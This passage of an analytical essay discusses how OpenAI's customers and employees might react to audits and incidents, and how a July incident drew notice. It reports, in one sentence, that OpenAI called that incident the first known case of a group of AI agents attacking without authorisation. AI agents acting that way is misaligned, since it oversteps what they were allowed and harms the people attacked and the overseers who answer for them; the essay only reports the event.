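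It would be more useful to know what OpenAI's customers and employees expect of one another. Mother Jones describes approval of the company's technology as plummeting, but gives no figures. Even a steep fall would show only what people think of the technology, not what they expect others to do. The surveys on court rulings have the same limitation. A researcher could ask business customers whether they would switch developers after an adverse audit, and how many other customers they think would switch. If most said they would leave but expected few others to, a public verdict might have a large effect.

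The July incident's prominence may also be hard to repeat. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told CBS that the incident had felt "very weird and unprecedented", and OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Later incidents will be less novel, so they may need a better-known victim or more serious harm to attract as much notice.
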